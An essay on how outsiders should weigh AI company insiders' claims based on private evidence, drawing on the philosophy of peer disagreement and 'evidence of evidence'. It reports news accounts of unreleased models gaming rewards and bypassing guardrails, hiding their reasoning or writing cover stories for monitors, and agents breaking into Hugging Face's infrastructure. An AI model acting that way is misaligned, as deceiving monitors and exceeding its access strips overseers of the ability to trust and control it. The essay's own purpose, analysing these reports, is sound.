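# Private Evidence Claimed by AI Company Insiders and What Outsiders Should Make of It

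## Company insiders, outsiders and epistemic peers

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They use and test new models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. The labs' current and recent employees, the insiders, therefore have private evidence about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Private evidence is evidence that one party to a disagreement has and the other has not seen. Outsiders such as academics, officials and journalists must judge the insiders' claims without it. How far they should believe those claims is partly a question about AI companies and partly an older question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, about how much another person's opinion should change one's own.

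On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published an example of such claims. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their newest internal models are safe to release. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

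Mills gave two technical reasons for the worry. First, labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives a reward for passing a task. A more capable model is also better at getting the reward by cheating, which can include going around a safety guardrail. Second, researchers have long had models write out their reasoning before answering so that a monitor can catch a bad plan, but newer models reach hard conclusions while writing down less. The sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or produce a "cover story" for the monitor.

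The article gave readers very little of the evidence for this. Mills printed no test data, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. Some of the sources work outside the two companies. The article did cite some public facts. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had described how OpenAI's agents broke into its infrastructure. The proof is good evidence that the unreleased models are very capable, and the attack is good evidence that at least one lab lost control of its agents at least once. But an outsider still cannot tell from either whether the newest models are beyond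 control, which was the new claim in the article.

The insiders also disagreed about what to do. Some think the control problem is fixable, while others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the labs and give the public access only through products for particular fields, such as science or enterprise work. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

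A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the spokesperson may have meant something else. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still to come, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. The spokesperson gave the example of delays to the early training of a recent model, which had allowed more security work. In the replies as Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson disputes the sources' description of the models.

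### Four kinds of claim

Readers should not accept or reject an article like this as a whole, because it contains at least four kinds of claim. Some are about what an unreleased model can do now, some are about what internal safety tests found, some are forecasts, and some are hints that there is something to worry about, without saying what it is.

Claims about present capability are often the most concrete. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model named Mythos Preview because of the damage hackers could do with it. Logan Graham, who heads the company's frontier red team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software and, unlike earlier models, could also write the code to exploit them. An outsider with the model's output could start checking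 that claim by counting the flaws. Other capability claims are much vaguer. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as seeing a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though not a jump like the one from its Opus 4.6 model to Mythos. A reader can learn the direction of the change from that phrase, but not much about its size.

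How much a safety test shows depends heavily on its details. According to Mills's sources, some internal models produce cover stories for their monitors. To weigh that report, one would want to know what instructions the models had, how many runs there were, how many contained a cover story, and who decided what counted as one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's own risk framework. That is a real result and a reasonable ground for delay, but it is a finding of uncertainty, and Astra could still be some way short of the threshold.

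Forecasts go beyond what any lab could have measured. One researcher told Mills that if companies go on to build models smarter than people, those models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Such models do not exist yet, so anyone making this forecast combines what they have seen at work with theory, extrapolation and temperament, and outsiders can read most of the theory for themselves. Departing employees often combine such forecasts with a judgment of their employer. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that it and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Coxon put his name to the warning, so others can look into his career and question him, which they cannot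 do with Mills's unnamed sources.

Other claims are only hints. A source told Axios in August, "There's a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers," and Mills similarly remarked that recent breakthroughs had "shocked researchers." A listener learns that certain people are worried or surprised, which is informative if those people don't worry easily. But the listener cannot judge whether the cause would worry anyone else, and it is hard to think of a later event that would show the hint was false.

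### Credence and epistemic peers

An outsider can believe these claims to varying degrees. Much of the philosophical work on disagreement uses credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes the usual scale, on which 1 is complete confidence that a proposition is true, 0 is complete confidence that it is false, and 0.5 is perfect indecision. Suppose an official has a credence of 0.1 that the labs are unable to control their newest models, and then reads the Axios article. The official's credence might reasonably rise to 0.12 or to 0.6, and the difference matters a good deal for policy.

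Philosophers have mostly approached such questions through a special case in which neither side has an advantage. Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) defines two people as epistemic peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it and equal in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Kelly took the term from Gary Gutting, who in 1982 had applied it to people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly added the requirement of equal evidence, or evidential parity, which an insider and an outsider plainly do not meet.

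Philosophers disagree about how strictly to read "equal". Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, describe a version in which peers "literally share all evidence", but concede that actual cases will rarely if ever fit it. Biro and Lampert argue in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence* that two people with identical evidence and abilities, who use those abilities equally well on the question, will reach the same conclusion. On their view, strict peers cannot disagree, and in life we meet only near-peers. Kelly favours a looser reading. We call two people the same height without measuring to the millimetre, and he thinks the everyday standards for equal intelligence or thoughtfulness are often about as forgiving.

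By that looser standard, the best candidates for peers in the Axios story are the insiders themselves. Those who think the control problem fixable and those who want training to stop work in the same few buildings, and presumably many of them have seen similar results. If so, the private evidence does not settle the matter even for people who have it. (They may of course have seen different parts of it, since an employee who works on one set of tests need not know the results of another.)

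Elga (2006) defines a peer differently in *Reflection and Disagreement*. You count someone as a peer on a claim if you think that, should the two of you disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. On this definition, evidence and intelligence matter only through their effect on the chance of being right, so an advantage in one could in principle make up for a deficit in the other. An insider who has seen the test results but has spent years among like-minded colleagues might be no more reliable on some forecast than a well-read outsider who has not seen the results. Whether private evidence ends peerhood thus depends partly on the definition used.

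### The restaurant bill

The standard example of disagreement between peers comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends have dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Everyone can see the bill. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and the other becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two have divided many bills before, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has had more wine tonight, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen concludes that the first diner should lower his confidence in $43 and raise his confidence in $45 until he gives the two answers roughly equal credence.

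This is conciliationism, the view that learning of a peer's disagreement should move one's own opinion towards the peer's. The friend's answer gives the diner evidence about his arithmetic, not about the bill, and on the record he has no reason to think the slip was hers. The strongest form of conciliationism, the equal weight view, counts a peer's opinion exactly as much as one's own. Kelly, who rejects the equal weight view, illustrates it with an agnostic who puts the probability that God exists at 0.5 and an atheist who puts it at 0.1. Both would have to move to 0.3.

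Elga defends equal weight by arguing that favouring one's own judgement would lead to unjustified confidence. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races, start out regarding each other as equally good at it, and never learn who won. If one of them is entitled to be 70% confident, each time they disagree, that the other made the mistake, then after enough races she is entitled to be extremely confident that she is the better judge. But she has only compared her answers with her friend's, which doesn't show how accurate either of them is.

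The opposing view is usually called steadfast. Kelly holds that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make it unreasonable to keep the same belief. What is reasonable typically depends on who has judged the evidence correctly. In the restaurant case, this would let the diner who added correctly keep his answer, while the one who slipped ought to change hers. But she is just as confident as he is, and the disagreement alone cannot show her that the mistake is hers. Kelly's later position gives the peer's opinion some weight as part of the total evidence, alongside the original evidence. *More Hope for Conciliationism* defends the conciliatory view but grants that philosophers have yet to settle whether evidence about one's own fallibility should change one's beliefs about the original question.

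The restaurant case suits conciliationists about as well as any example could, because the sum is simple and the diners have a long record of who was right. Even so, if the friend says each share of a modest dinner is $280 and the diner's own figure is $28, the diner may stick with $28. Elga explains that equal weight allows this because the diner should go by what he would have thought before doing the sum, which is that if his friend's answer struck him as insane, the friend had probably made the error. An outsider who finds the insiders' fears outlandish may want to make the same exception, but plenty of insiders find the outsiders' calm absurd. Elga adds that if the friend finds the diner's answer just as absurd, and past disagreements of that sort have gone either way about equally often, the two answers again deserve equal weight.

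All of this concerns people who have the same evidence. When one party has more, the two camps largely agree. Kelly, who defends the steadfast view, says that if I know you have all my evidence and more, it makes sense for me to treat your beliefs as a sign of what that evidence supports. Christensen likewise thinks I should change my belief if I have reason to think my friend has more evidence. But Kelly's example stipulates that I know about the extra evidence, and an outsider usually has only the insider's word for it. The insider may also lack something the outsider has. Feldman and Warfield describe a case closer to the outsider's, in which a weather forecaster disagrees with a respected competitor who may, for all she knows, have information she lacks. They leave open whether the notion of a peer helps in such a case.

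Suppose the friend at dinner says each share is $45 because there is a further charge on the back of the bill, then puts the bill in her pocket. Her record at mental arithmetic now matters much less. The other diner has to consider whether there is a charge, whether she read it correctly, and why she won't show it. Outsiders are in roughly the same position when an insider says "I have seen something you have not", and they have to work out how confident they should be in the insider's claim.

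## Whether withheld evidence ends peerhood

One quick way to deal with the insiders' claims is to point out that insiders and outsiders are not epistemic peers, so that neither has to worry about disagreeing with the other. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Epistemic peers share their evidence on the question that divides them.
2. The insider has evidence that the outsider lacks.
3. So the insider and the outsider are not peers.
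4. Only disagreement with a peer gives someone a reason to revise a belief.
5. So neither the insider nor the outsider needs to revise.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion is hard to accept because it would let people protect their opinions by learning less. By this reasoning, an official who had read nothing about AI could ignore almost everyone who had, because their evidence would differ from hers.

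The argument's least troublesome premise is that the insider has extra evidence, but that evidence has to bear on the question. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's coding scores knows more than outsiders do about what it can build, but perhaps nothing more about whether the company could shut it down. Even if the insider has seen something relevant, the argument still assumes that people are peers only if they have the same evidence, and that disagreement from anyone who isn't a peer counts for nothing.

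### How much evidence peers have to share

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that the force of a disagreement depends on how confident a person was entitled to be beforehand and on what she knows about her own state of mind. Lackey's idea of a peer is correspondingly relaxed. Besong's *Disagreeing with Confidence* explains that, on this view, two people in an ordinary disagreement are peers if each would have thought the other about equally likely to be right before the dispute arose. Their evidence need only be roughly symmetrical. If everything remotely relevant has to match, Lackey writes, "epistemic peers begin to sound very much like epistemic clones".

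Besong gives an example in which the two sides have quite different evidence. Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat, recognises him as his student Tom Grabit, and calls out Tom's name, and the thief runs. Keith's colleague Terence, who also knows Tom, replies that Tom had told him he would be thousands of miles away at a conference, and that Tom has an identical twin. Each had evidence the other lacked, but Besong thinks their evidence is roughly on a par, and that Keith would be dogmatic to stay as sure as he was. If that is right, a person can have private evidence and still be a peer, provided the other side has evidence of about equal worth.

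Rough symmetry is harder to define. King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem? or A Good Peer is Hard to Find*, describes two detectives, Holmes and Mason, who share all the evidence in a murder case except the clue that establishes the defendant's guilt, which only Holmes has. Their evidence is nearly identical in volume, yet Holmes can reasonably stand firm when Mason says the defendant is innocent. So one can't measure symmetry by counting documents. A few pages of internal transcripts are a tiny fraction of what has been written about AI risk, but if they show a model deceiving its monitor, they may settle whether that model ever does so. They would do much less to settle whether AI will turn out badly for humanity.

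Elga's definition of a peer depends on the chance of being mistaken and does not require shared evidence. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, similarly defines peers as people in an equally good epistemic position, and infers that they are equally likely to be right. An outsider who uses Elga's test should set aside her own reasoning about the disputed claim and ask how often she would be right in a dispute of this kind with someone who had seen the results. She would presumably rarely be right about what an unreleased model did in a test last week, but she might expect to be right about half the time about the state of the world in fifteen years. The same insider would then be her superior about the model's behavior and her peer about the forecast, although the insider has private evidence in both cases.

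King keeps the strict definition and argues that real peers are then rare. Two metaphysicians with similar training, who have read and debated each other for years, will still know of somewhat different arguments. To know all the same ones, they would need to read the same books, go to the same conferences and study for the same number of hours, which few people do. Peers must also be equally good at judging the evidence they share, and each needs good reason to think the other has the same evidence and judges it equally well. King concludes that on any complicated subject, people seldom meet someone they have reason to regard as a peer.

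Combined with the premise that only a peer's disagreement matters, this would make nearly all disagreement harmless. King warns against that inference because in most disputes it is unclear who has the better evidence or judges it better, which he finds worrying in itself. He sketches a principle that a sceptic might use: your belief is not rational if you know that another person denies it and you have no reason to think your overall position makes you more likely to be right. King finds this plausible but leaves open how often people are in that situation. An outsider who is confident that the labs have their models under control could well be in it. She may have good reasons for her view, but she also needs a reason to think she is better placed than the employees Mills spoke to, and the most obvious difference between them favours the employees.

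### When the other person knows more

The premise that only peers' disagreement calls for revision is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who is not your peer may be better placed than you to judge, or worse placed. Elga gives the example of a local weather forecaster, about whom he thinks, "she's got all the information that I have—and more." If her probability of rain is 60%, so is his. He adopts her estimate even though her extra information means she is not his peer.

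Elga's equal weight view has a general form that covers advisers with more evidence. When an outsider learns that an adviser disagrees with her, her confidence that she is right should equal the probability she would have given beforehand to being right if they disagreed. If the adviser is a peer, that probability is 50%. If she thinks an insider with access to the test results would be right four times out of five when they disagree, she should be only 20% confident that she is right this time. In this case the insider's extra evidence ends their peerhood, but it makes the insider's disagreement count for more than a peer's would.

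Chen and Worsnip's *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* in effect explains why someone might think that withheld evidence ends peerhood. Most philosophers have treated a peer's disagreement as a sign that one has reasoned badly, as in the restaurant case, and that interpretation does require the two to share their evidence. But Chen and Worsnip point out that an opinion is also ordinary testimony. If a reliable person tells me that the bridge is closed, I have some evidence that it is closed, and it would be strange if her words counted for nothing just because I had thought it was open. Testimony requires only that the speaker be generally reliable, and it still counts when I have reasoned perfectly well, because the speaker may have evidence that I lack.

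This fits the outsider's case rather well. Suppose she has studied the published research carefully and concluded that current models are controllable. An insider's dissent gives her little reason to think she misread the research, but it is evidence that her conclusion is false, because the research may have left something out.

### Two jurors and a sealed exhibit

A modified jury case makes it easier to see who has reason to change their verdict. Kelly, as Biro and Lampert report, imagines two jurors with the same evidence and equally good judgement who reach opposite verdicts. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are two such jurors, and during a recess a clerk mistakenly hands Ruth an exhibit that the judge has sealed. The judge lets her stay on the jury, though a real judge might well not, but forbids her to describe what she saw. In the jury room Ruth votes guilty and Daniel votes not guilty. Ruth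 says she voted that way because of the exhibit.

Daniel surely can't ignore Ruth's guilty vote, although the five-step argument implies that he can. He knows that she heard everything he heard and weighs evidence as well as he does, so there is a fair chance that he would vote guilty too if he had seen the exhibit. Ruth has much less reason to move towards his view, because he reached it without the exhibit, from testimony she also heard.

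Ruth and Daniel are still peers about the testimony they both heard, and they can discuss it separately from the exhibit. If Ruth thinks the testimony alone proves guilt and Daniel thinks it alone points to innocence, at least one of them has probably misjudged it, and the exhibit can't explain that part of their disagreement. Insiders and outsiders could do the same with published research. An outsider might ask an insider, "What would you think if you had only seen what I have seen?" If the insider says they would be just as alarmed, the private results don't explain their disagreement.

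Daniel should also consider what Ruth thought before the recess. If she had been sure of the defendant's guilt since the first morning, her vote is weak evidence about the exhibit, because she would probably have voted the same way without seeing it. If she had been arguing for acquittal and changed her mind during the recess, Daniel can infer that the exhibit is strong. Similarly, an employee who joined a lab already expecting disaster gives weaker evidence about the lab's results than a colleague who became worried after seeing them.

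Now suppose that Ruth was ill on the afternoon when the alibi witness testified. Each juror has then seen something the other has not. Elga has a rule for advisers who lack some of one's own information. If I have secretly been seeding the clouds and a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, I should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, not her 5%. Likewise, Daniel should try to judge how Ruth would vote if she had heard the witness. But he can hardly do this without knowing what the exhibit is, because a photograph of the defendant at the scene would refute the alibi, while a letter revealing a motive would not.

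### Evidence of evidence

Daniel has not seen the exhibit, so one could object that he has no new evidence of guilt and has only learned that Ruth has some. Richard Feldman answered this kind of objection with the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence", meaning that evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, illustrate its appeal with a news report that cancer researchers have found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent phone use. Other things being equal, readers should become more confident of the link, even though they have not seen the data.

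Biro and Lampert are not convinced. They argue that when someone claims to have evidence, the listener learns only that the speaker thinks he has it. If a respected colleague starts saying that Lyndon Johnson was behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, they say, we have good reason to think him a "whacko" until we see his evidence. They accept that it can be sensible to defer to someone who knows better, but they call this relying on authority rather than having evidence. I doubt that the distinction matters much to someone who has to decide what to believe. The Johnson example works because almost everyone already thinks it very unlikely that good evidence of such a plot exists. A court exhibit that incriminates a defendant, or an internal test that a model failed, is not so improbable.

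*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson 2011) makes a more precise objection. Someone draws a card at random from a standard deck, and John knows which card it is. We learn only that it is black. This raises the probability that John knows it is the ace of spades from 1/52 to 1/26, and that knowledge would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. So learning the colour gives us evidence that John has evidence of an ace, but it gives us no evidence of an ace, because the probability that the card is an ace is still 1/13.

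Tal and Comesaña reply that this works only if the principle is about one specific piece of evidence. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John has seen the ace of spades, but no more likely that he has seen some ace or other, since 2/26 equals 4/52. Outsiders usually hear that alarming evidence exists without hearing what it is, so they need the version about "some evidence or other". But Tal and Comesaña agree that a variant by William Roche refutes that version too. There, John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black then doubles the chance that John has conclusive evidence of an ace, but leaves the chance that the card is an ace unchanged.

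Roche also supplied a repair, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* (2014). Let H be the disputed claim, T the proposition that the speaker has strong evidence for H, and R the speaker's report. T screens off R from H if, once we know whether T is true, learning R makes no further difference to the probability of H. In that case simple algebra gives:

P(H given R) − P(H) = [P(H given T) − P(H given not-T)] × [P(T given R) − P(T)]

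If H is more likely when the evidence exists, and the report makes it more likely that the evidence exists, both brackets are positive and the report must raise the probability of H. Suppose Daniel thinks the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty if the exhibit is incriminating and 30% likely if it isn't, and Ruth's vote raises his credence that it is incriminating from 0.2 to 0.6. His credence in guilt should then rise by (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.24, from 0.42 to 0.66.

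Roche's card case violates the screening-off condition. If the card is not the ace of spades, it has a 3/51 chance of being another ace. If it is also black, only the ace of clubs remains and the chance falls to 1/25. Learning that the card is black therefore lowers the chance of another ace, but it also raises the chance of the ace of spades. The two effects cancel exactly, so the colour doesn't change the overall chance of an ace.

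Something similar could happen with AI companies. Suppose a company announces that its tests caught an unreleased model deceiving its monitor. The announcement is evidence that the model is deceptive, but also that the company runs tests good enough to catch deception and is willing to report it, which makes it less likely to release a deceptive model by accident. An outsider should clearly become more worried that the model is deceptive, but has to weigh both effects to judge whether the company endangers the public.

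Philosophers have not agreed on a general version of the principle. Tal and Comesaña proposed one that, roughly, excludes cases where the first piece of evidence defeats the support that the second would provide. Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, argued that their version is false. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks that Moretti's objection and another by Roche both fail, but offers his own counterexample. The dispute may matter less in practice than it appears to. If evidence is whatever raises a claim's probability, the formula guarantees that an insider's report counts as evidence unless it also bears on the claim in some other way, and an outsider can check for that case by case.

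### Withheld evidence and incommunicable evidence

If the judge unsealed the exhibit, Daniel could have Ruth's evidence within a minute. Peter van Inwagen describes evidence of this sort in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's collection. In his example, you and I both think Jane is honest until I come across a well-hidden document proving that she has been defrauding her employers. I am now better placed than you to judge her honesty, through no fault of yours, and I could remove that advantage by showing you the document.

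Van Inwagen contrasts this with evidence that a person cannot pass on. He sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and he can't explain how he knows. He wonders whether something similar explains his disagreement about free will with the philosopher David Lewis, who understood every argument van Inwagen had and still came to the opposite view. He suggests that some quirk of his brain may let him see a logical connection that Lewis could not see and that he himself cannot put into words. But he finds this hard to believe, because he disagrees with able philosophers on a great many questions and would have to be the one with the lucky quirk every time.

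Private religious experience raises the same problem. A theist may have a sense of God's presence that she can describe but not share, and an atheist may find it just as obvious that there is no God. King notes that hearing a description of an experience does not give the listener the same evidence as having it. Feldman, in a passage that Tal and Comesaña quote, accepts that each side may have private evidence of this kind but argues that, since each knows the other has an insight too, neither can prefer their own just because it "happens to occur inside of him."

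Most of what AI insiders refer to is like the document about Jane. An outsider could read test logs, transcripts and scores, whatever a company's reasons for withholding them. But some may be closer to van Inwagen's knowledge of his wife. A researcher who has worked with a model for months might feel that it behaves differently when people are watching, but be unable to point to a single transcript that shows it. If the company published all its logs, outsiders would still lack that feeling, and they might not find anything in the logs to support it.

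When an insider withholds a document, outsiders can ask to see it, or ask that somebody else see it, and a refusal needs explaining. When an insider can't put the evidence into words, failure to produce it isn't suspicious, and outsiders should instead ask how often that person's hunches have been right before. Van Inwagen's doubt about himself also applies here. It is quite believable that a researcher has a feel for one model that they can't explain, but less believable that the same researcher's unexplained feelings also support their side on timelines, regulation and the failings of rival labs.

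### When each side says the other is not its peer

The insider can say to the outsider, "You haven't seen the results." The outsider can reply that the insider hasn't weighed the public research, such as independent evaluations, criticism of the labs' test methods, or the long record of failed predictions about technology. Both could be telling the truth, and each then thinks the other is missing the crucial evidence.

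Elga gives an example in which someone denies a friend peerhood even though neither is withholding evidence. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann doesn't count Beth as a peer on the question because she thinks Beth is wrong about many connected ones, such as whether human beings have souls. Elga gives only Ann's side, but Beth can reason the same way about Ann. An insider who expects rapid progress and an academic who thinks benchmarks exaggerate what models can do are in much the same position. They disagree about many connected questions, and each can cite the other's answers to some as grounds for distrusting their answer to another. Elga thinks that people who share most of an outlook and differ on only a few linked questions may have to treat each other as peers, or nearly so. That probably describes many of the disputes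 between lab employees and outside safety researchers.

Lackey's view gives both sides another excuse to stand firm. As Besong explains it, someone who is justifiably very confident can do so if she also knows more about her own condition than about her opponent's. I may know that I am not exhausted or depressed without knowing this about you, but you can say the same about me. People nearly always know more about themselves than about those they argue with, so two confident opponents could nearly always dismiss each other. Besong regards this as too dogmatic, which seems right for the dispute about AI.

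When the insider and the outsider each say "you are not my peer", they agree that they are not peers, because peerhood is mutual. They disagree about which of them is better placed to judge, and at most one of them can be right about that. To find out, they would have to compare how far the insider's view would shift after a proper look at the public research with how far the outsider's would shift after a look at the withheld results.

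An insider who has neglected the public research can go and read it, and many insiders wrote some of it, but an outsider can't read the internal results however diligent she is. An outsider who complains that an insider has neglected the public research should therefore check whether this is true, for instance by looking at what that insider has published. If it is true, the insider may have as much reason to revise their view as she has to revise hers. If it isn't, the insider has all her evidence and more, and she should do most of the revising. If the internal results turn out to have little bearing on the question, the two may be peers on it after all. The fact that the insider has seen something the outsider hasn't therefore doesn't settle whether they are peers.

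## How much more employees of AI companies know

How much an outsider should update on an insider's claims depends partly on how much more the insider knows. In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris gave a median guess of 2.5 months for this advantage in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He heads Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit outside the frontier labs.

### The crystal ball

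Shlegeris defines the number by comparing two hypothetical ways of learning more. One is a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. The other is a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that normally comes with it. The number is the n at which he would find the two equally useful for learning things that help make AI go well. He leaves out the job's other advantages, such as using the newest models for research.

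He isn't very sure of the answer. The median figure from the AI company staff he asked was similar, but he doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey.

Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months compares the value of two kinds of information, rather than measuring how long company secrets take to come out. The crystal ball would show him the next 2.5 months of releases from every company, along with new papers and laws, few of which he would learn about by being hired. The job would show him things about one company that he might otherwise never find out. He judges the two to be worth about the same to him, so a company could keep a secret for a year without proving him wrong. The figure also averages over everything that matters to his work, so an insider may be much further ahead on a narrow question.

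Shlegeris also has unusually good sources. He talks to lab researchers all the time, hears the industry's rumours, and occasionally picks up what sounds like a leak. Friends at the labs who want him to be well informed tell him things that are little known but not commercially important. A civil servant has none of these sources, so she would learn everything from the job that Shlegeris would, plus what he already hears from his friends. The crystal ball would also be less useful to her, because it shows only what its owner will know, and in 2.5 months she still won't be hearing the rumours. Both differences make n larger. Shlegeris gives a figure only for himself, and for most people 2.5 months is probably a minimum.

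### Safety work, capabilities and algorithms

Shlegeris thinks the most valuable inside information is about safety work. Employees know much more than he does about how their company trains current models to behave, which problems keep turning up, and how staff deal with them. His main example is character training, meant to give a model stable values and a personality. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' personas, but Shlegeris says outsiders know very little about how the companies carry out the training. He thinks it may matter a good deal how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, because this could affect whether a model ends up scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while pretending to share those of its developers.

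Employees also learn how their colleagues and managers react to signs of trouble. This is hard to judge from outside, though it isn't exactly secret, and knowing one company's managers doesn't help much in judging another's.

Shlegeris knows some AI company employees whose views on the risk from misaligned AI changed moderately after they learned how their company trains its models and handles problems. Others told him that the inside information made little difference, and he describes nobody whose views changed dramatically. He gives no numbers and doesn't say which way the first group's views changed. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence available on how much insiders' opinions depend on what they see at work.

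He ranks early knowledge of what models can do somewhat lower, though it has sometimes been very valuable. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. During those months its staff, unlike outsiders, could see that the model was more intelligent than one might have expected. The method behind o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, existed by November 2023 under the name Q*. OpenAI kept the method secret for about ten months, until o1 came out in September 2024. An academic who argued in the summer of 2024 that language models had stalled at reasoning would not have seen the contrary results that some people at OpenAI already had.

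AI developments surprise insiders too. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it, and V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, was much better than most staff at American companies seem to have expected.

Shlegeris puts secret algorithms last. He doubts that the labs have many, partly because open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, are not far behind despite having less computing power and worse data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability as of October 2026. This small gap may make the secrets look less important than they are. Shlegeris concedes that developers of open-weight models probably trained them partly on the output of closed ones. This shortcut, called distillation, lets a developer copy much of a model's ability without knowing how its maker produced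 it.

Shlegeris names three algorithmic secrets that mattered for safety. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI's staff also learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains. And they had the reasoning method behind o1, although he has heard that they wrongly assumed the other companies knew about it. The finding about reinforcement learning was, if anything, a reason to expect slower progress, so private evidence can be reassuring as well as alarming.

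Shlegeris also wishes he knew more about how the labs train reasoning models now. Even if a company rewards a model only for its final answer, the habits the model learns for writing answers may spill over into its written reasoning, which could then look cleaner than whatever produced the answer. An outsider would want to know about this before deciding how sinister it is that internal models write cover stories for their monitors, as Mills reported.

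### What one employee sees

No employee sees all of this, because AI companies compartmentalize some of their work. Shlegeris guesses that working as a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher like him knows and what the chief executive knows. That could still leave a lot unknown, and working as a recruiter or a lawyer presumably closes less of the gap.

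Employees also know little about rival companies. Like everyone else, they have to wait for announcements or rely on rumours, though the rumours can be good. Shlegeris often hears about one company from friends at another. Senior people seem to have the same problem. When OpenAI published its pretraining results in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). His concern makes sense only if competitors knew less before. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the data was a valuable contribution and that labs rarely share this kind of information.

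An employee who says "the labs" can't control their models is therefore drawing on inside knowledge of one company, perhaps only one part of it, and on hearsay about the others. Shlegeris knows of relatively little that was common knowledge across the frontier companies but not public. Together, Mills's sources could know much more than any one person, if they had seen different things and were not repeating the same few stories.

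### How long companies use models before releasing them

The delay between internal use and release is easier to measure than the value of inside information, but people measure it from different starting points. Shlegeris's seven-month figure for GPT-4 counts from the end of pretraining. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before that release, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had trained its Sonnet model nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by then, in June and October 2024, and Amodei didn't specify which he meant. The delay was about two to five months if he meant the June version and six to nine if he meant the October one.

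More recent estimates are mostly vague. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) names three models that Anthropic and OpenAI apparently used internally before releasing them (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5), and adds that a company may use a model internally without ever releasing it. In that case, there is no delay between internal use and release to measure. Outsiders may still hear about such a model, as when Anthropic published test results for Mythos a month after starting to use it internally.

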